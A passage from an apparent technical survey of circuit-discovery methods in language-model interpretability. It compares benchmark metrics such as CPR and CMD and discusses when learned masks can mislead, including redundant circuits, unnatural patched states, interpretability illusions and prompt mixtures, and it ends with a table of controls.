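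$$f = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{empty}}}{LD_{\text{model}} - LD_{\text{empty}}}$$

where $LD_{\text{empty}}$ is the logit difference when the circuit contains nothing. One score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, and higher is better. The other, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

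CPR and CMD can rank the same methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0 at three sizes, and another's have 1.0, 1.8 and 1.4. Averaged over the three sizes, CPR is 0.93 for the first method and 1.4 for the second, so the second is better on CPR, where higher is better. CMD is 0.07 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the first is better on CMD, where lower is better. A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. Faithfulness above 1 improves CPR but worsens CMD, because CMD measures how far the circuit is from matching the full model.

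In the causal variable localization track, methods look for the features of a hidden vector that carry one variable of a causal model, and are scored by interchange intervention accuracy. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to split activations into many candidate features without targets from a causal model. Their features did no better than the vector's ordinary entries. In the circuit track, attribution and mask optimization did best. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the two best attribution methods were EAP and the version of EAP-IG that averages between input vectors.

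These results support learned masks in general more than DCM in particular. The circuit track scores a mask on how well it preserves a whole behaviour, so including late components that carry the finished answer helps the score. The variable track tests for one step of a computation, but within a hidden vector. Neither track directly tests the original use of DCM, which was to find the heads across many layers that perform one subtask.

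*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, in which new entries improved on the first results. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track and made notable gains by combining methods and adding regularization, which penalizes complex solutions. In one entry, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores that different methods gave each edge, for example by taking their average, minimum or maximum. They also tried using the scores from EAP-IG as the starting point for another method, so attribution, which takes little compute, can be used together with searches that take more. The only team in the variable track entered two methods and improved on the earlier results by using low-dimensional and nonlinear projections of the activations.

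Work from 2026 has mostly tried to fix the weaknesses of individual scores. The second-order correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* improved both circuits and single-head scores, but not in all six settings tested. The main exception was the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* keeps the structure of EAP and EAP-IG but replaces the gradient calculation, and reports good results on edges in Llama 3.1.

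*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that interchange interventions usually score one variable at a time. Its method, MAttr, instead learns the scores by training with masks that cover everything outside the top $k$ variables. MAttr's rankings differ from those of older methods mainly in where they place the MLP blocks. The two LLaMA-13B lists also differ in their MLP blocks, with none in common.

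*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tests more directly whether it helps to account for interactions between components. On twelve combinations of model and task from MIB, its interaction-aware method, JuntaLearner, found circuits that were more faithful overall than circuits built from exact individual effects. This supports Yan and colleagues' case against ranking, because approximation error can't explain the difference when the individual effects are exact.

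Whether JuntaLearner or MAttr does better depends on the score. MAttr's circuits reached high faithfulness at smaller sizes and had a higher CPR, but most of the CPR advantage came from faithfulness above 1. JuntaLearner did far better on CMD, with an average distance of about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92. The researchers did not tune JuntaLearner for each task, although they had used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 to choose how it scores its training sets.

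## When a mask that satisfies the desiderata can mislead

Suppose a mask of ten components meets every desideratum on fresh prompts. To conclude that these ten are the parts of the model that fetch x, a researcher needs five premises:

1. Separate components perform the subtask, so there is something for a mask to find.
2. Only those components meet the desiderata.
3. The patched model stays in states that it also reaches on ordinary prompts.
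4. The optimiser found structure that the model already uses, instead of creating the effect through its choice of patch.
5. The prompts represent the task, and the model handles all of them in the same way.

Any of these can be false even when the scores are high. But they are not all equally doubtful for DCM, because much of the published criticism is about methods that have far more freedom than choosing among whole heads.

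### Whether there are separate components to find

The method partly tests the first premise, because a mask would score badly if every head mixed the value of x with the operator. A good score shows that swapping the selected heads changes the value of x and leaves the operator alone, but those heads may also have other functions, and other heads may also help retrieve x.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) give some direct evidence on separability. They trained small transformers to predict the next step of proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Some tasks needed one proof rule and others combined several. For each combined task, they identified the components in its circuit that were in none of the single-rule circuits. In a model with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, removing these components lowered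 accuracy on the five combined tasks from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%. Accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or above.

The model had parts that mattered for combining rules but hardly at all for applying them. How much they mattered varied widely, though, and on at least one combined task they barely mattered. The zeroed weights also make this a favourable case, since researchers train models this way to make their circuits smaller and easier to inspect, whereas LLaMA-13B had no such training.

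### Several sets can pass the same tests

The second premise fails in a simple case. Suppose head A copies x to the final token, and a few layers later MLP block B rewrites it in the form that the adder uses. B reads only A's output, and nothing else reads that output. Patching A from the alternate prompt gives B the new x, and patching B inserts the same value one step later. The two patches therefore give identical outputs on every possible triple, including those with third-value targets, and each incurs the same penalty. The desiderata can show that x's value passes through A and B, but not which of them moved it to the final token. To determine that, a researcher needs path patching or the knowledge that an MLP block can't read from other tokens. MLP 27 in LLaMA-13B may be a relay like B.

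It is hard to measure how common such ambiguity is in a trained network, because there are usually too many sets of components to try. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every set. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations.

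They also worked in the other direction, which is closer to DCM. They started with an algorithm for XOR and used interchange interventions to search for neurons that carried its intermediate values. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 places.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

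We should not expect these counts to hold for language models. XOR has four possible inputs, which allow only 16 ordered pairs of original and alternate, and each pair tests a single true-or-false output, so a wrong explanation has a good chance of passing. A two-digit sum is a much stricter test, since a wrong set of components would match the target's first digit only about one time in nine. But even in language models, perfect interchange accuracy doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that sparsity can tell us which explanation is right. They ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node, which is what DCM's penalty would have us do.

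Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in real language models, the five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and the model should continue by copying the target. The researchers grouped words into four bands by how common they were in the training data. Four conditions each used words from one band, and a fifth mixed the bands. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, with newly drawn words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

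In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all three runs of the same condition. Yet a circuit's performance on another run's test prompts was within 2% of its performance on its own. The edges that ACDC selected for only one band were also not specific to that band. Adding them to the edges common to all conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band.

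To check that these tests can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. Ablations showed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The researchers conclude from their Pythia results that a discovery algorithm samples from a family of interchangeable circuits, so a different list of edges is not evidence of a different mechanism.

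ACDC is more prone to this than DCM because it may keep either of two redundant routes. But DCM's choice can also be arbitrary when there is a relay like B. Two searches on LLaMA-13B agreed on five components out of ten, and the other five in each list may have been substitutes for those in the other list. Scoring each list on the other study's prompts would help to show whether they were.

Agreement between lists can be as misleading as disagreement. Sheng and Fu compared the top ten attention heads in an ordinary model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The lists had a Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both) of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But they had ranked heads by number of connections, and many heads tied. Their software broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered head, which tended to put the same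 heads in both lists. Breaking ties at random lowered the index to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

In another of their tests, the groups of connections found by repeated extraction from a single model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size. DCM learns continuous weights and selects few components, so ties and chance would explain little of the agreement between its runs. With a denser mask, the overlap would need to be compared with that of random selections.

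### States the model never visits

Patching combines activations from two prompts, and the result may be one that no single prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that this happens easily in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside the natural region, whatever its shape, unless the region is a box aligned with the axes, meaning each entry varies independently of the others.

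They also measured the effect in practice for three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. All three produced activations farther from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

Grant and colleagues do not regard this as damaging in itself. A divergence is harmless if it does not affect later layers. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, giving it an unusual size but the same sign does not change the output. A divergence is harmful if it makes the model do something it never does on natural inputs. Their example is a small network that outputs A when the sum of three hidden units is above zero. On natural inputs of class A, either the first or the second unit is active, and the third is inactive on all natural inputs. Adding the average difference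 between the classes to two inputs of class B made the network output A both times, as a successful intervention should. But in one of the two cases, it did so only because the third unit had become active. The experiment seemed to confirm how the network recognises A, although it had activated a unit that plays no role in recognising A on natural inputs.

The same patch can have delayed effects. Suppose the network is extended with a signal from the context and a third possible answer, C. The patched network switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75, but the unpatched network never answers C while the signal is below 1. A researcher who tested the patch only with weak signals would miss this effect.

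Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out by the final layer does not invalidate a claim about the output, but it can invalidate one about the layers in between.

Their remedy is an additional training loss. For each patch, they collect natural activations in which the variables have the values that the patch is supposed to produce, and average them to get a vector $h_{CL}$. The loss rewards a patched activation $\hat h$ for being close to this average in position and direction:

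$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

With a small weight on this loss, Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model produced less divergence and lost no accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training only on a modified version of the loss reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments with less divergence also tended to work better on classes outside the training set. The researchers caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden effects but doesn't eliminate it, and that their loss can't distinguish harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

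The problem is milder for a binary mask over heads, because each patched head passes on a complete activation from a real prompt, and only the combination of activations can be unnatural. Suppose two heads copy x and the mask includes only one of them. Later layers then receive a 9 from one head and a 6 from the other, which would not happen on any prompt. If the mask includes every head that carries x, a value dependence patch gives later layers roughly what they would receive on the alternate prompt. Unnatural states are therefore mainly a risk with incomplete masks and with the fractional weights used during training.

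The idea behind the remedy also gives a check that needs no training. If we patch x from "x=9, y=3, x-y=" into "x=6, y=2, x+y=", the model should behave as it does on the unpatched prompt "x=9, y=2, x+y=". A researcher can run both and compare the final token's residual stream at each layer after the last patched head. A large difference would be a reason to look for heads the mask has missed.

### Effects that the search creates

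The fourth premise is disputed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a learned direction can make the model behave as if a feature had changed, even when the model does not store the feature in that direction. The patch does this by activating a dormant pathway, which has no effect on the model's output on ordinary prompts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation has three entries. The first two both hold x, but later layers read only the first of these. The third is 0 on every prompt, but later layers would respond if it changed, because they compute x as the first entry plus twice the third. The original prompt has x=6 and y=2, which gives the activation (6, 6, 0). The alternate prompt has x=9 and y=2, which gives (9, 9, 0).

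| Part replaced | Patched activation | x as read | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| first entry | (9, 6, 0) | 9 | 11 |
| second entry | (6, 9, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| third entry | (6, 6, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| second and third entries | (6, 9, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| part along the direction (0, 1, 1) | (6, 7.5, 1.5) | 9 | 11 |

The last patch gives the right answer without changing the entry that the model uses. The second entry differs between the prompts, and the slanted direction moves half of that difference into the third entry, where later layers respond to it. This works for any two values of x, so neither more prompts nor third-value targets would reveal the problem. Comparing the patched activations with natural ones would reveal it, because the third entry is 1.5 after the patch and 0 on every real prompt.

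Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under the technical definition, so the test can reject explanations that its proponents would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, the reply also argues that an explanation from DAS remains useful if it lets us predict and control the model's behaviour.

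That last defence is a good one if the goal is to steer a model, but it is weaker if the goal is to find where the model stores x, which is the purpose of DCM. In the example, the slanted direction controls the answer perfectly even though it is the wrong location for x.

A mask over whole components can't produce this illusion. As the table shows, swapping an entry that never varies, an entry that nothing reads, or both has no effect. The same is true of heads. The illusion requires a search that can combine both kinds of entry in a single direction, as DAS can. A mask over heads could still create an effect by patching a combination that activates a later component, as in the network with the silent third unit, but it can only patch in whole activations from real prompts.

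The version of DCM that masks singular vectors lies in between. Its candidate directions come from stored activations, so they exclude any direction in which those activations have no component. In the example, all the stored activations lie along (1, 1, 0), and swapping along that direction gives the natural activation (9, 9, 0). Real activations are less regular, and a singular vector could still combine a direction in which they vary only slightly with other directions.

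A more general objection concerns the maps that translate between activations and variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if these maps can be arbitrarily complex, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. Intuitively, a powerful enough map could identify the prompt from the activation and compute the variable's value, even if the network never did. We would then learn nothing about the network from perfect agreement. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues point out that causal abstraction doesn't require that restriction. Without an assumption about how networks store information, there is no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be.

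The proof doesn't apply to a binary mask over heads, because a mask involves no translation. The patched value goes straight into the model's own later layers, which have to use it. Restricting the search to these masks strongly assumes that the model keeps x in whole heads. If that assumption is wrong, the search will probably produce a mask that fails, which is a safer error than a map that succeeds on any network.

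### Prompts that mix several mechanisms

DCM returns one set of components even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this situation with circuits in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They built a dataset that was half addition and half questions about which object is in which box, then used EAP-IG to find one circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

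| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| the mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can do the other's task, but the circuit for the mixture does both at least as well as the specialised circuits. Its high faithfulness doesn't show that it combines two mechanisms, but its overlap with the single-task circuits does. Of its edges, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither.

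The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of names involved. They tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models to see whether the circuit from one variant was still faithful on the other. The circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

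The 7 pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because in a one-way pair one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. The circuits differed in function in most of the 136 pairs, whereas in Pythia they differed only in their edges. In both studies, the transfer test settled whether the circuits differed in function.

A similar mixture could arise in DCM. Suppose head P fetches x for addition and head M fetches it for subtraction. A mask with both heads meets value dependence on every prompt. It fails operation invariance if P doesn't fetch x on subtraction prompts, because patching P's output from a subtraction prompt into an addition prompt then removes x and makes the answer wrong. But if both heads always fetch x, and later layers use only the one that matches the operation, the mask passes, and the claim to have found shared circuitry would be false. To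 check for this, a researcher could patch each head separately and score addition and subtraction separately, or train one mask per operation and test each on the other operation.

This requires knowing which groups of prompts to compare. Rai and colleagues propose to find the groups automatically by recording which edges matter most on each prompt and clustering prompts with similar patterns. They then look for a circuit in each cluster. The clusters separated different tasks completely. They also separated the two variants in all 7 pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, though the researchers had specified the number of clusters. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. The method seems to detect large differences in mechanism but not subtle ones.

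Li and colleagues' procedure suits DCM better because it groups prompts by whether swapping activations between them works. Davies and colleagues' mask missed the value dependence target on some test problems. If those problems form a group of their own, such as sums with a carry, that would suggest a second mechanism, while failures scattered at random would suggest noise.

### Controls

Six controls address these premises. None of them is sufficient alone, because each leaves some other explanation open.

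| Control | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| held-out operation | a mask that fits quirks of the training operations | a relay such as B; two mechanisms that both cover the new operation |
| third-value targets | a set that inserts the alternate prompt's finished answer | a relay; a dormant pathway along a learned direction |
| repeated seeds | a list that depends on one starting point or one sample of problems | an equally good set that the search always passes over |
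| random masks of equal size | the possibility that patching any ten components would do | other well-chosen sets |
| randomly initialised model | an effect that the search could produce in any network of this design | the wrong choice of components in the trained model |
| specificity tests | a patch that changes much more than the subtask | side effects on prompts that nobody tried |

Davies and colleagues ran the first control, with multiplication. Operation invariance is a narrow test of specificity. They do not report any of the other four controls.

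Repeated runs with different seeds should vary both the initial weights and the training problems, because either can change which components the search selects. If the runs select different components, the next step is to score each run's mask on the other runs' test problems to see whether the masks are interchangeable. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments.

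**Random masks** can be too weak a baseline. Ten components chosen at random would usually leave the answer unchanged, so almost any learned mask would beat them on value dependence. A harder comparison would draw nine heads from layers 11 to 19 and one MLP block from nearby, to test whether the learned mask's heads matter more than their neighbours. Sheng and Fu matched their random controls by layer and component type in this way. An even harder comparison would train masks on targets shuffled among the prompts, to measure how well the optimiser can do when there is nothing to find.

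**A randomly initialised model** can serve as a control. It can't do arithmetic, so the targets would have to be its own outputs on the alternate prompt for value dependence and on the original prompt for operation invariance. If a search in this model also found ten components that met both desiderata on fresh prompts, then meeting them in LLaMA-13B would mean little. We would expect the search for a binary mask to fail in the untrained model, because no training has made particular heads carry x. The control matters more for learned rotations and most for nonlinear maps, where the search itself can supply the missing structure.

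Specificity tests can also use prompts that don't involve arithmetic. If the ten components carry only the value of x, patching them from a prompt with x=9 should change the answer to "x=6, y=2, x=" from 6 to 9. It should leave the answer to "x=6, y=2, y=" at 2 and have no effect on answers to questions about other subjects.
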